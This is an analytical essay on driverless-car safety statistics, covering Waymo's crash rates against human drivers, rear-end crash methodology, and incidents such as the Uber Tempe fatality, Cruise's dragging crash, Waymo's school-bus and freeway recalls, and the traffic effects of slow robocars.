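Four crashes in about a month could be a good or a poor record for Tesla's robotaxis, depending on how far they drove. The rate would be one crash per million miles if they drove 4 million miles, but ten per million if they drove 400,000. The severity of the crashes isn't enough to judge by either, because a small fleet with a dangerous fault might have only mild crashes for months.

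The Standing General Order covers only American roads, so it leaves out Chinese robotaxi fleets such as Baidu's Apollo Go. To compare one of them with Waymo, researchers would need a record of every crash above a stated severity, the miles driven with nobody at the wheel, and the crash rate of human drivers on the same Chinese streets. They would need the human rate because whichever fleet has more crashes per mile could still be the bigger improvement on its local drivers.

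Waymo's record doesn't show how safe any of these companies' cars are, because they use different sensors and software, and the companies decide for themselves when a car is ready to drive without a supervisor.

### Why driver-assistance crashes don't answer the question

Some studies get larger samples by combining driverless cars with cars that only assist a human driver. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman, 2025) analyzes more than 2,000 crash reports covering both kinds. Tesla, whose customers use driver assistance in their own cars, filed the most. In nearly half of the crashes, the automated car was going between 11 and 60 mph, and airbags went off in most of them. In Teoh's data, which leave out driver assistance, the car was going faster than 10 mph in only 16% of crashes and was stopped in 58%.

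Part of this contrast comes from the reporting rule, which for years required companies to report almost any contact involving a driverless car but only the more serious crashes of cars with driver assistance. The rest comes from how the cars are driven. People tend to use driver assistance on fast, simple roads, and its crashes usually involve a lapse by the supervising driver, which can't happen in a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel.

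A study by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) also mixes driver-assistance and driverless cars in its automated group. It matched crashes of automated vehicles with human drivers' crashes in similar circumstances, and is often cited for its finding that automated vehicles do worse at dawn and dusk and when turning. For driverless cars, the finding about turning fits badly with Waymo's record, since its cars show their largest improvement over human drivers in crashes at intersections.

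Matching crashes also can't replace mileage data. If human drivers had 90 crashes in daylight and 10 at dusk, and automated cars driving the same miles at the same times had 30 and 10, the automated cars would be as safe as people at dusk and three times as safe in daylight. But dusk would account for 25% of the automated cars' crashes and only 10% of the human drivers', so it would look like a weakness in a study that starts from crashes.

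## Do other drivers crash into cautious driverless cars?

A careful car can help cause a crash by stopping when the driver behind expects it to go, even if it is legally blameless. In a rear-end crash, the vehicle behind is called the striking vehicle, and the one ahead is called the struck vehicle.

### The early test cars

The first crash reports raised the worry that other drivers hit cautious driverless cars. Schoettle and Sivak counted 11 crashes in about 1.2 million miles of self-driving up to September 2015, nearly all of it by Google's test cars. Eight were rear-end crashes, and in eight the self-driving car was stopped or going no faster than 5 mph. The cars had 9.1 crashes per million miles, compared with 1.9 for conventional vehicles.

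The research didn't show that following the rules made the cars twice as likely to crash, although the Christian Science Monitor's *Should driverless vehicles break the law to increase safety?* interpreted it that way. The figure for human drivers was too low for a fair comparison, because it came from police records and counted crashes rather than vehicles in crashes. When Schoettle and Sivak adjusted for unreported crashes, their best estimate of the crash rate was still higher for self-driving cars, but the margins of error overlapped.

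Schoettle did think that the cars surprised people, telling reporters that they were "a little faster to react, taking drivers behind them off guard." Government Technology quoted him as saying that people who recognized the cars wanted to get in front of them, in case they stopped unexpectedly. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, examined 12 early crashes and also found that in most of the ones where another driver was at fault, that driver seemed to have expected the self-driving car to do something else. This explanation is plausible, but it is an interpretation of short accident reports, and people also run into ordinary cars that they expected to move.

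Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017) analyzed 26 crashes in *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*. About 62% were rear-end crashes, roughly double the share among conventional vehicles. In 60% of the crashes, the two vehicles' speeds differed by less than 10 mph. A human was driving the only test car that rear-ended another vehicle.

Favarò and colleagues suggested that rear-end crashes were the main problem left because the technology was preventing other kinds. Their numbers don't establish this. The test cars had one reported crash per 42,000 miles, compared with one per 500,000 for conventional vehicles. Even without rear-end crashes, the test cars' rate was higher than the rate of all crashes for conventional vehicles. Most of that gap probably comes from the reporting of tiny bumps, but the raw figures still can't show that the test cars were better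 at avoiding any kind of crash.

### A larger share of fewer crashes

The IIHS study gives a fairer comparison because Teoh and colleagues excluded bumps that a reasonable person would not report. The table below gives the study's crash rates per million miles for Waymo's driverless cars and for human drivers. The first two rows cover crashes between two vehicles.

| Type of crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
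|---|---|---|---|
| Struck from behind | 0.43 | 0.26 | −40% |
| Striking the vehicle ahead | 0.43 | 0.04 | −91% |
| All other crashes | 3.19 | 0.98 | −69% |
| Total | 4.06 | 1.28 | −68% |

Waymo's cars are struck from behind at a lower rate than the human drivers' cars, but these crashes make up 20% of Waymo's crashes and only 11% of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo's share is higher because its rate of other crashes is even further below the human rate.

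The 40% reduction is uncertain because it is based on 13 crashes, compared with about 22 expected at the human rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.35 to 1.03, so Waymo's cars could be struck about a third as often as human-driven ones, or slightly more often. The 91% reduction in striking other vehicles is based on only two crashes, but its interval, 0.02 to 0.37, is well below the ratio of 1 that would mean equal rates.

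Teoh and colleagues also excluded 209 of the 262 front-to-rear crashes that all companies had reported, because they were too minor. Drivers might tap the bumpers of robotaxis more often than those of other cars, and this study would not detect it. But such minor crashes would add few injuries.

### How often people hit Waymo's cars from behind

Waymo's more recent figures cover 271.3 million miles, over which its cars were in 88 front-to-rear crashes that injured someone, 48% fewer than the 169 expected of human drivers. They were in 34 front-to-rear crashes that set off an airbag, compared with an expected 57.

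These totals include both striking and struck vehicles. Every rear-end crash between two vehicles has one of each, so human drivers would be struck in about half of the 169 crashes, or 85. Waymo's cars seldom hit the vehicle ahead. If they were struck in all 88 of their crashes, people hit them about as often as they hit human-driven cars. If they hit the other vehicle in a tenth of the 88, they were struck in 79, only 7% below the human figure.

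| Front-to-rear crashes | Expected of human drivers | Struck vehicles among these | Waymo's total | Waymo's struck cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone injured | 169 | about 85 | 88 | 79 to 88 |
| Airbag deployed | 57 | about 29 | 34 | 31 to 34 |

Most or all of Waymo's 48% reduction therefore seems to come from its cars running into other people less often. Its cars are at most slightly less likely to be struck than human-driven ones. They may even be more likely to be struck, because the expected number of injury crashes includes Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the expected number of struck vehicles would be about 57. The airbag figures, which don't need the correction, suggest that Waymo's cars are struck slightly more often, although the difference of two to five crashes could easily be chance.

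This result is less favorable to Waymo than the 40% reduction in the IIHS study, but that study's interval is wide enough for the two to be compatible. The best estimate from both is that drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind about as often as they hit each other, or perhaps somewhat less often. This is unsurprising because even an excellent driver has little control over the car behind.

It also falls far short of showing that caution makes the cars dangerous overall. If Waymo's driving style raised the rate of injury crashes in which its cars were struck to 20% above the human rate, that would add about 17 crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes of all kinds than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Even if the true reduction is much smaller, 17 extra crashes would offset little of it.

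### What the striking ratio assumes

Jang's method doesn't need mileage data, so it can include companies that don't publish any. It divides the number of rear-end crashes in which a driverless car hit another vehicle by the number in which a driverless car was hit. In crashes that caused a clear injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, the ratio was 0.121 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), meaning driverless cars were hit about eight times for each time they hit another vehicle. For human drivers as a whole, the ratio is 1, assuming each crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle.

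This method, called quasi-induced exposure, treats struck vehicles as a rough sample of the traffic. If bad drivers hit whoever happens to be ahead of them, a fleet that drives twice as many miles should be struck about twice as often. Researchers can then use the number of struck cars in place of the missing mileage.

Abrupt braking would break this assumption. Suppose human drivers strike 20 vehicles over some distance and are struck 20 times. Over the same distance, an automated fleet strikes 10 vehicles and is struck 20 times, so its ratio of 0.5 correctly reflects that it strikes other vehicles half as often. If the fleet then starts braking abruptly, and still strikes 10 vehicles but is struck 40 times, its ratio falls to 0.25. This looks like an improvement even though the fleet is struck twice as often as before.

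Jang tested for this by checking whether the driverless cars were stationary at impact. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, 65% of driverless cars were stationary, compared with 6% of human-driven ones. But in rear-end crashes, driverless cars were stationary less often than human-driven ones (52% compared with 65%). Jang concluded that the data showed no sign of the bias. The test is weak, though, because a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when the driver behind hits it.

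Crash rates per mile are a better test of whether abrupt braking explains the low ratio. Teoh and colleagues counted two striking cars and 13 struck cars, a ratio of 0.15, which is close to Jang's. Waymo's cars were not struck much more often per mile than human-driven ones, so abrupt braking can't be the main reason for the low ratio. For companies other than Waymo, Jang's ratio was 0.143, with an interval from zero to 0.45. Nobody can check that figure against mileage, so those companies' cars might be good at avoiding the car ahead, unusually likely to get hit, or both.

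The wording of the companies' reports may also favor their cars. Jang's language model, working from the companies' descriptions, recognized only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle, so Jang based the ratio on the contact points. Teoh and colleagues relied on the descriptions and may have missed a few crashes in which a Waymo was the striking vehicle, though three people reading carefully are less likely to be misled than the model was.

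### When caution contributes to a crash

The car's behavior can matter in individual crashes even when averages don't show it. Understanding AI found that another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of the 78 serious crashes it reviewed.

| What the Waymo was doing | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Stopped at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
| Moving | 13 |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or vehicle | 6 |
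| Stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger | 4 |
| Stopped in a line of cars that a speeding car hit | 1 |

Half of these Waymos were stopped at a sign or a light, where any law-abiding driver would stop. Some of the other stops are more doubtful. One Waymo stopped because it had detected a "potential nearby emergency vehicle", which may not have existed. Engineers call braking for something that isn't there phantom braking. Another Waymo started to move, then stopped and turned on its hazard lights, and Waymo gave no reason. In a crash outside the 48, when a dog ran into the road in Phoenix, a Waymo braked and changed lanes, as a human driver might well have done, and the car behind hit the Waymo.

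A February 2026 report copied by Platform Aeronaut describes a more ordinary case in San Francisco. A Waymo waiting to turn left moved forward when the light turned green, then stopped to yield to oncoming traffic. The car behind also moved forward and hit it. The Waymo was right to yield, but a driver who sees the car ahead set off may assume it will complete the turn. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) lists left turns like this as a typical setting for rear-end crashes, along with signals, stop signs and ramps where the automated car waits to merge. Human drivers have to stop in these places too, so the pattern doesn't show that the automated cars stopped when they shouldn't have.

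Teoh and colleagues judged who had contributed most to each crash. Across all companies, 53 front-to-rear crashes were serious enough to count. The automated car hit the other vehicle in three of them, but was or may have been the main contributor in seven. So in at least four crashes, the automated car may have been mostly responsible even though it was the one hit. That is about 8% of the automated cars that were hit, which suggests that bad stops contribute to a small share of these crashes.

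Drivers may also cut in more closely ahead of a car that they expect to give way. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses Waymo's sensor recordings to compare 706 times drivers cut in ahead of a Waymo with 3,172 times they cut in ahead of a human-driven car nearby. The median gap was 7.6 metres ahead of a Waymo and 9.6 metres ahead of a human-driven car. The difference was about the same among cars moving at similar speeds.

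It is less clear that this is dangerous. In 91% of the cut-ins ahead of a Waymo, the two cars were not getting closer at the moment of entry, and gaps under 5 metres were rarer than with human-driven cars (9% compared with 14%). The Waymos slowed by a median of 2.4 km/h in the next two seconds, compared with 1.4 km/h for human drivers, a small difference for anyone following behind. Alhuraish and colleagues cite three earlier studies with a more worrying finding, that people follow automated vehicles more closely than human-driven ones, which leaves them less time to react. But if closer following has increased the number of struck Waymos, the increase is too small to stand out in the crash data.

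### Crashes that never touch the robotaxi

A more serious gap is that Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a robotaxi brakes suddenly and the car behind it stops in time, a third car may hit the second and leave the robotaxi untouched.

On a rainy Saturday in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not yet approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it in the next two minutes and 18 seconds. Then an SUV tried to pass and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane, though neither vehicle touched the Waymo. The truck broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two passengers complained of back pain.

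Waymo addresses the danger of robotaxis stopping unexpectedly by noting on its website that its figures include crashes in which another vehicle hits the stopped Waymo. That is true, but it doesn't cover the US 101 crash, which involved no contact with the Waymo. Understanding AI found one other crash of this kind among the 78. A car rear-ended a vehicle two places behind a Waymo, but the description doesn't establish that the Waymo contributed to the crash.

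Two out of 78 is a small share, but it is a minimum because companies can report only the crashes they know about. They must report crashes to which their cars allegedly contributed, even without contact, but if the robotaxi has already driven away, people might not connect it with the crash.

Waymo's cars were in about 182 injury crashes, compared with the 1,023 predicted by its benchmark for human drivers. To close that gap, they would have to provoke more than four unrecorded injury crashes for every one in which they were hit or hit somebody, which is hard to believe. If Waymo's true rate is only half the human rate, one unrecorded crash for every recorded one would be enough. Even this calculation is unfair to Waymo, because human drivers also provoke crashes by braking badly and stopping in stupid places, and the benchmark leaves those crashes out.

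The best way to find these crashes would be to count every crash on streets with many robotaxis and compare the trend with the trend on similar streets with few. Researchers wouldn't need to know which car provoked which crash, but they would need many robotaxis in one area. If robotaxis were a small share of traffic, their effect would be too small to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year changes.

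Stopped robotaxis create opportunities for crashes by giving other drivers something to avoid. Nearly 1,600 Waymos stopped for at least two minutes during San Francisco's power outage in December 2025, according to The Machine Herald (2026), which summarized a TechCrunch report. People had to move more than 60 of them by hand. In Miami, a passenger wrote that a Waymo had braked hard at the edge of its service area and blocked a highway on-ramp for 45 minutes while several cars swerved around it. There was no crash. These incidents don't show how many crashes such stoppages lead to.

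### Cars and shuttles with a speed cap

Waymo's cars generally drive at about the speed limit, so their record is weak evidence about cars capped well below it. Google's 25 mph prototype is the closest test. A police officer stopped one in Mountain View for holding up traffic but did not issue a ticket, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A first for Google's self-driving car* (2015). California law prohibits driving so slowly that it blocks normal traffic, except where safety or the law requires it. As Crowe explained, the prototype belonged to a class of low-speed vehicles allowed on roads with limits of up to 35 mph. Google could therefore legally send it onto streets where it could not keep up with traffic.

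Google was also testing Lexus SUVs without that cap, and Favarò and colleagues calculated a somewhat higher crash rate for the prototype than for the Lexus cars. But their list of crashes shows that a person was driving in two of the prototype's ten crashes and in none of the Lexus cars' 12, not counting cases in which the test driver took over just before impact, and the result changes if those two crashes are excluded.

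| | Prototype | Lexus |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | 403,226 | 649,841 |
| Crashes | 10 | 12 |
| Crashes without those in manual driving | 8 | 12 |
| Rate per million miles | 19.8 | 18.5 |
| Crashes that injured someone | 0 | 2 |

The rates are almost the same, so there is no sign that the cap made people run into the prototype more often. But there were so few crashes that the prototype's true rate could have been anywhere from about 60% lower than the Lexus's to nearly three times as high. The prototype also could not use fast roads, and Google may have tested the two cars on different streets. None of the prototype's crashes caused injuries, as expected for a slow car on slow roads, but the Lexus cars had only two injury crashes, too few to conclude much from the difference.

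In November 2017, an even slower vehicle, a Navya shuttle with a top speed of 16 mph, had a collision in Las Vegas on its first day of carrying the public. *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US safety board that investigates transport accidents, describes how a rule meant to make a vehicle cautious can fail. Navya had programmed the shuttle to stop 3 metres from any obstacle. It detected a delivery truck reversing into an alley, slowed down and stopped about 3 metres away. The truck kept moving, and eleven seconds later its front tire hit the shuttle.

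The truck driver had seen the shuttle and assumed it would stop at a reasonable distance. Police cited him for improper backing. But a human driver in the shuttle's place would probably have sounded the horn or reversed. The shuttle's attendant could have done either with a hand-held controller, but it was in a storage compartment, and he and the passengers waved at the truck instead. The operator, Keolis, later told attendants to keep the controller within reach. The crash supports the complaint that stopping is not always enough. It also supports the case for low speed, because nobody was hurt and the damage was minor. But it is only one crash, and calculating a crash rate would require the shuttles' mileage and a count of their other crashes.

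Low speed does less to protect passengers from the shuttle's own braking. If a shuttle brakes hard at 16 mph, a standing passenger keeps moving forward until they grab or hit something. The Las Vegas shuttle had room for four people to stand, and three of its 11 seats had no belts. If a shuttle stops for a false alarm and a passenger is hurt in a fall, its caution has caused an injury without a collision. Rear-end crash rates leave out such injuries, so a shuttle that brakes too readily could have a low crash rate and still hurt its passengers.

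## What dangers do driverless cars add that human drivers do not?

Driverless cars can crash less often than human drivers and still fail in ways that an attentive person would not. This is the best argument that they are inherently dangerous. A computer may detect a pedestrian and not brake, or drive on with somebody trapped under the car. Because the cars share software, the rest of the fleet may make the same mistake.

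### Failures that have hurt people

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving while a supervisor sat at the wheel. According to the NTSB's 2019 final report, the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The car was then about 110 metres away and could have stopped in about 32 metres at the deceleration assumed earlier.

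The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving into the car's path. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. When the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, a rule prevented the car from braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms, an extreme version of the trade-off that Cooper and Levy describe.

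The NTSB named the supervisor's distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. It thought an attentive person would probably have had time to react, so a sober driver watching the road would be unlikely to make the software's mistake.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, and fled. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over and clear the lane. The car set off again, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that her legs were in view of a side camera the whole time, but the software did not keep track of them.

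Pulling over is sensible after most minor crashes. A human driver who had felt that impact would probably have got out to look, although the driver who hit her first did not.

Cruise recalled 950 cars and estimated that, without a fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If every such collision caused a serious injury, this fault alone would add 0.01 to 0.1 serious crashes per million miles, or about 5% to 48% of the human benchmark of 0.21 serious or fatal crashes per million miles. A fleet could therefore have a fault this serious and still have fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers.

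Cruise also left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA and later paid a $1.5 million penalty. The omission was itself a serious failure, because the safety statistics for driverless cars depend heavily on what companies report.

### Would a human driver have hit the child in Santa Monica?

On January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica at about 8:30 a.m. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report, describes five cars queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth car and ran into the road between that car and the large SUV ahead of it. The Waymo was doing 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked but still hit her. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

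Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car slowed to under 6 mph before contact, and that in the company's model a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. Koopman disagreed with the comparison. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that a careful driver would have adapted to the chaos of school drop-off beforehand or taken another route, and so would not have needed a panic stop. Cummings wanted Waymo to release the video.

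The formula for impact speed helps to separate these arguments. Braking that takes a car from 17 mph to 6 mph would bring a slower car to a complete stop over the same distance if its initial speed was no more than

*√(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph*

If the Waymo had kept to 15 mph, the speed limit 40 feet earlier, it would probably have stopped just short of her. At 25 mph, the limit where it hit her, it would have struck her at 19 mph or more.

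A human driver would have needed to go even slower to stop in time. Waymo's figures imply that the human in its model starts braking about a third of a second after the car does. If both brake at 6 metres per second squared, that human could be going no faster than roughly 12 or 13 mph. Some parents would drive that slowly past a line of cars outside a school, but many drivers would not.

Waymo is therefore probably right that its car reacted faster than a person would have. But Koopman is right that this doesn't settle whether 17 mph was slow enough, because a comparison that starts when the child appears can't measure caution before that moment. The NTSB's account somewhat strengthens his case. Early reports had the girl running out from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB describes a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time, which is a clearer warning that a child might get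 out. In June, Waymo (2026) presented a newer model of a competent human driver and said it could be extended to cover adaptive driving.

NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" given the time, the school and the children nearby. In March, the NTSB was still determining the probable cause of the collision. A November news report on Waymo mentioned NHTSA's investigation but gave no result.

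### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and children are getting on or off. Waymo's cars repeatedly broke this rule in autumn 2025, and the company explained why in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo designed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. This caused no known trouble until a software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive past the stop arm. The first known case was on September 22. Waymo finished updating all 3,067 cars on November 17. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

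The violations continued, and Austin's school district had counted 19 so far that school year. According to The Robot Report, the district complained that five came after Waymo had promised that an update would solve the problem. In one of the 19, a student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, and an NHTSA official followed this up in an email (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

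At 7:55 on a school morning the following January, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). This was a different fault from the one Waymo had fixed, because the software had stopped the car correctly and it drove on after the assistant's wrong answer.

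Five human drivers also passed the same bus that morning, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for it. A fair comparison would require knowing how many stopped school buses Waymos and human drivers each encountered, and how many they passed.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update was an adequate fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after Waymo had finished the update. That is worrying, but even if the update made violations much rarer, most could still have come after it, because the known fault lasted about two months and NHTSA then had almost a year to collect more cases.

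Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is encouraging but not conclusive, because police don't see every violation.

### Closed lanes, floods and police

Waymo also had to update its cars after some drove into freeway construction zones. In April 2026, six drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, five of them on the same day. On May 18, seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software could fail to recognize a construction zone, or give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated 3,871 cars in June and began returning to freeways on June 25.

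Waymo cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). These may include one on November 5, when three cars entered closed lanes on US 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo changed its software again on November 6. Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed (Wilkins, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, 2026).

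California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also cited a Waymo that had tried to pass highway patrol cars while they were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo then stopped using freeways in every market. This was its second halt in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

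Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven incidents in October and November, but eleven incidents are too few for this to be very reassuring. Even if one such incident in five injured somebody, there would be about a 9% chance of no injuries in eleven. Construction workers on foot have little protection from a car at freeway speed, so the DMV had good reason not to wait.

Driverless cars can also detect a hazard and fail to stop for it. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo detected water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going into a flooded section it could not cross. Better sensors would not have solved this problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars that might slow but not stop in that situation.

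### One fault in every car

In each of its school-bus, construction-zone and flood recall filings, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect. When one Waymo enters a closed lane, the rest of the fleet may therefore be prone to the same mistake, whereas one human driver's mistake is little evidence of how the next driver will behave.

A fleet's average crash rate is a poor guide to its worst day, because a faulty software update could make many cars crash at once. Suppose two large fleets each average one injury crash a day. Fleet A's crashes are independent of one another. Fleet B has only 265 ordinary crashes a year, but once in ten years a faulty update causes 1,000 crashes in a single day.

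| | Ordinary crashes in ten years | Crashes from the faulty update | Total | Likely worst day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet A | 3,650 | 0 | 3,650 | 6 crashes |
| Fleet B | 2,650 | 1,000 | 3,650 | About 1,000 crashes |

In the nine years without the faulty update, Fleet B has 27% fewer crashes than Fleet A and looks clearly safer. Hospitals could treat Fleet A's victims on any day of the decade, but the victims of Fleet B's faulty update would overwhelm them.

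The contrast with human drivers is less stark than this, because ice or fog can cause many human crashes in one morning, and a company would presumably stop its cars long before the thousandth crash. Nothing in Waymo's record resembles Fleet B's bad day, but when several cars make the same mistake within hours, the pattern is the same on a small scale. The possible damage grows with the size of the fleet and the weight of its vehicles. California's rules have allowed permits for driverless vehicles over 10,001 pounds since April 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

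### Outages and attacks

Driverless cars can also fail together when nothing is wrong with their driving. In June 2022, nearly 60 Cruise cars stopped around San Francisco after losing contact with a company server, WIRED reported. The city's power outage in December 2025 stopped far more Waymos. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant. During the outage, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the cars waited in the road.

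More assistants would shorten such a queue, but a company is unlikely to keep enough staff for the worst hour of the year. A failure at one site could also affect cars in several states if the company has no backup. According to the NTSB, the assistants in both the Austin and Santa Monica cases were in Novi, Michigan.

These outages mainly blocked roads, but stopped cars can also do harm by causing crashes or delaying ambulances and fire engines. In August 2023, San Francisco's fire department reported that two stopped Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a patient who later died. Cruise disputed this and said that traffic could get past. Nobody has shown that the patient would have survived if the ambulance had reached the hospital sooner.

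An attack that takes control of a whole robotaxi fleet is still hypothetical, but hackers have already carried out parts of one. In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely took control of a Jeep on a highway while a journalist who had agreed to the test was at the wheel, and its maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2022, hackers sent dozens of Yandex taxis to one address in Moscow and caused a traffic jam. Those taxis had human drivers, who could still avoid hitting people. A robotaxi has no driver to step in, although an attacker who can send it to an address can't necessarily steer it or disable its brakes. Crash records can't show how likely an attack on a whole fleet is, because attackers choose when to act and may wait until a fleet is large.

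### How well have the fixes worked?

The usual reply is that a shared fault is also easier to correct. When one person learns to stop for school buses, other drivers don't improve, but Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in 12 days. It also restricted its whole fleet on the day of the flood incident, though these measures have had mixed results.

| Problem | Cars recalled | Response | What followed |
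|---|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | 3,067 | Software update, November 2025 | More violations; new federal investigation |
| Flooded fast roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive, April 2026 | Permanent fix still in development in May |
| Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software update, June 2026 | Eleven more closed-lane incidents |
| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving, November 2026 | No permanent fix yet |
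| Police hand signals | 4,488 | Software update before the recall | Too recent to judge |

The last two recalls date from November 19, 2026. The hand-signal recall concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police told them to.

A car that never uses freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane. Software updates have been less reliable than keeping cars away from a danger. Engineers can remove a cause they know about much more easily than they can prove there are no others. Waymo's school-bus and construction-zone updates may each have fixed the fault it had identified, but the same dangerous behavior returned, at least once for a different reason.

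Even a perfect fix takes time. Waymo finished updating its cars eight weeks after the first known school-bus case. According to NHTSA, the fleet drove about two million miles a week that autumn, so it covered roughly 16 million miles in that time.

This record weakens the claim that companies can quickly correct any fault, but it doesn't cancel Waymo's advantage in ordinary crashes. The rate of crashes that set off an airbag appears to have halved over the period when these faults occurred. Most of the faults led to no known injury, whereas human drivers injure people every day by driving drunk, distracted or too fast.

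A software update can spread a fault as efficiently as a fix, and the school-bus problem began with an update. Companies can limit the damage by updating a few cars first. If Fleet B had sent its faulty update to only 5% of its cars, it would have had about 50 crashes that day instead of 1,000. But a small trial reveals only faults that appear often enough for someone to notice. Waymo took about four weeks to deploy its August release broadly, and its first known school-bus case came after that.

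## Would slow robocars slow other drivers down?

When Wales lowered its speed limit, the new limit applied to every driver. But a fleet of slow robocars can slow human drivers only by getting in their way or by changing their habits.

### Stuck behind a robocar

On a street with one lane each way and no room to overtake, nobody can drive faster than the car ahead for long, so a line of cars moves at the speed its slowest driver chooses. Suppose that 5% of cars are robocars that keep to the limit, scattered at random through the traffic. The chance that a driver with ten cars ahead in the line is behind at least one robocar is

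*1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40*

A small share of robocars could therefore hold back a much larger share of drivers. The effect is weaker near the front of a line, where a driver with only two cars ahead has a 10% chance of being held back.

A passing lane weakens it much more, because a driver gets stuck only if something blocks both lanes.

| Robocars' share of traffic | One lane: a robocar among the ten cars ahead | Two lanes: a robocar among the ten cars ahead in both | Two lanes: the very next car in both is a robocar |
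|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 16% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 65% | 42% | 1% |
| 20% | 89% | 80% | 4% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 25% |

With ten cars ahead in each lane, a driver can still weave between two robocars unless they are almost side by side, so the 16% is too high for a road with 5% robocars. The 0.25% is too low for dense traffic, where there may be no gap to move into.

Searson and colleagues looked for a "critical mass" of speed-limited cars, a share above which the network-wide benefits grow rapidly. The single-lane figures suggest there is no such threshold, because the first few robocars make the most difference. On a two-lane road where drivers have room to change lanes and pass, doubling the share of robocars quadruples the chance of being blocked, so robocars would have little effect until they were common.

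A driver must also catch up with a robocar before it can get in the way. Someone doing 30 mph who starts 100 metres behind a robocar doing 25 mph will cover 600 metres before reaching it, and may turn off first. In very heavy traffic, nobody can speed anyway. Robocars should therefore obstruct drivers most in moderate traffic, when cars are close enough to form lines but still have room to exceed the limit.

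The 40% figure also leaves out slow human drivers. If half of all drivers already keep to the limit, a line of ten cars almost always contains one of them, so a robocar would barely slow the line further.

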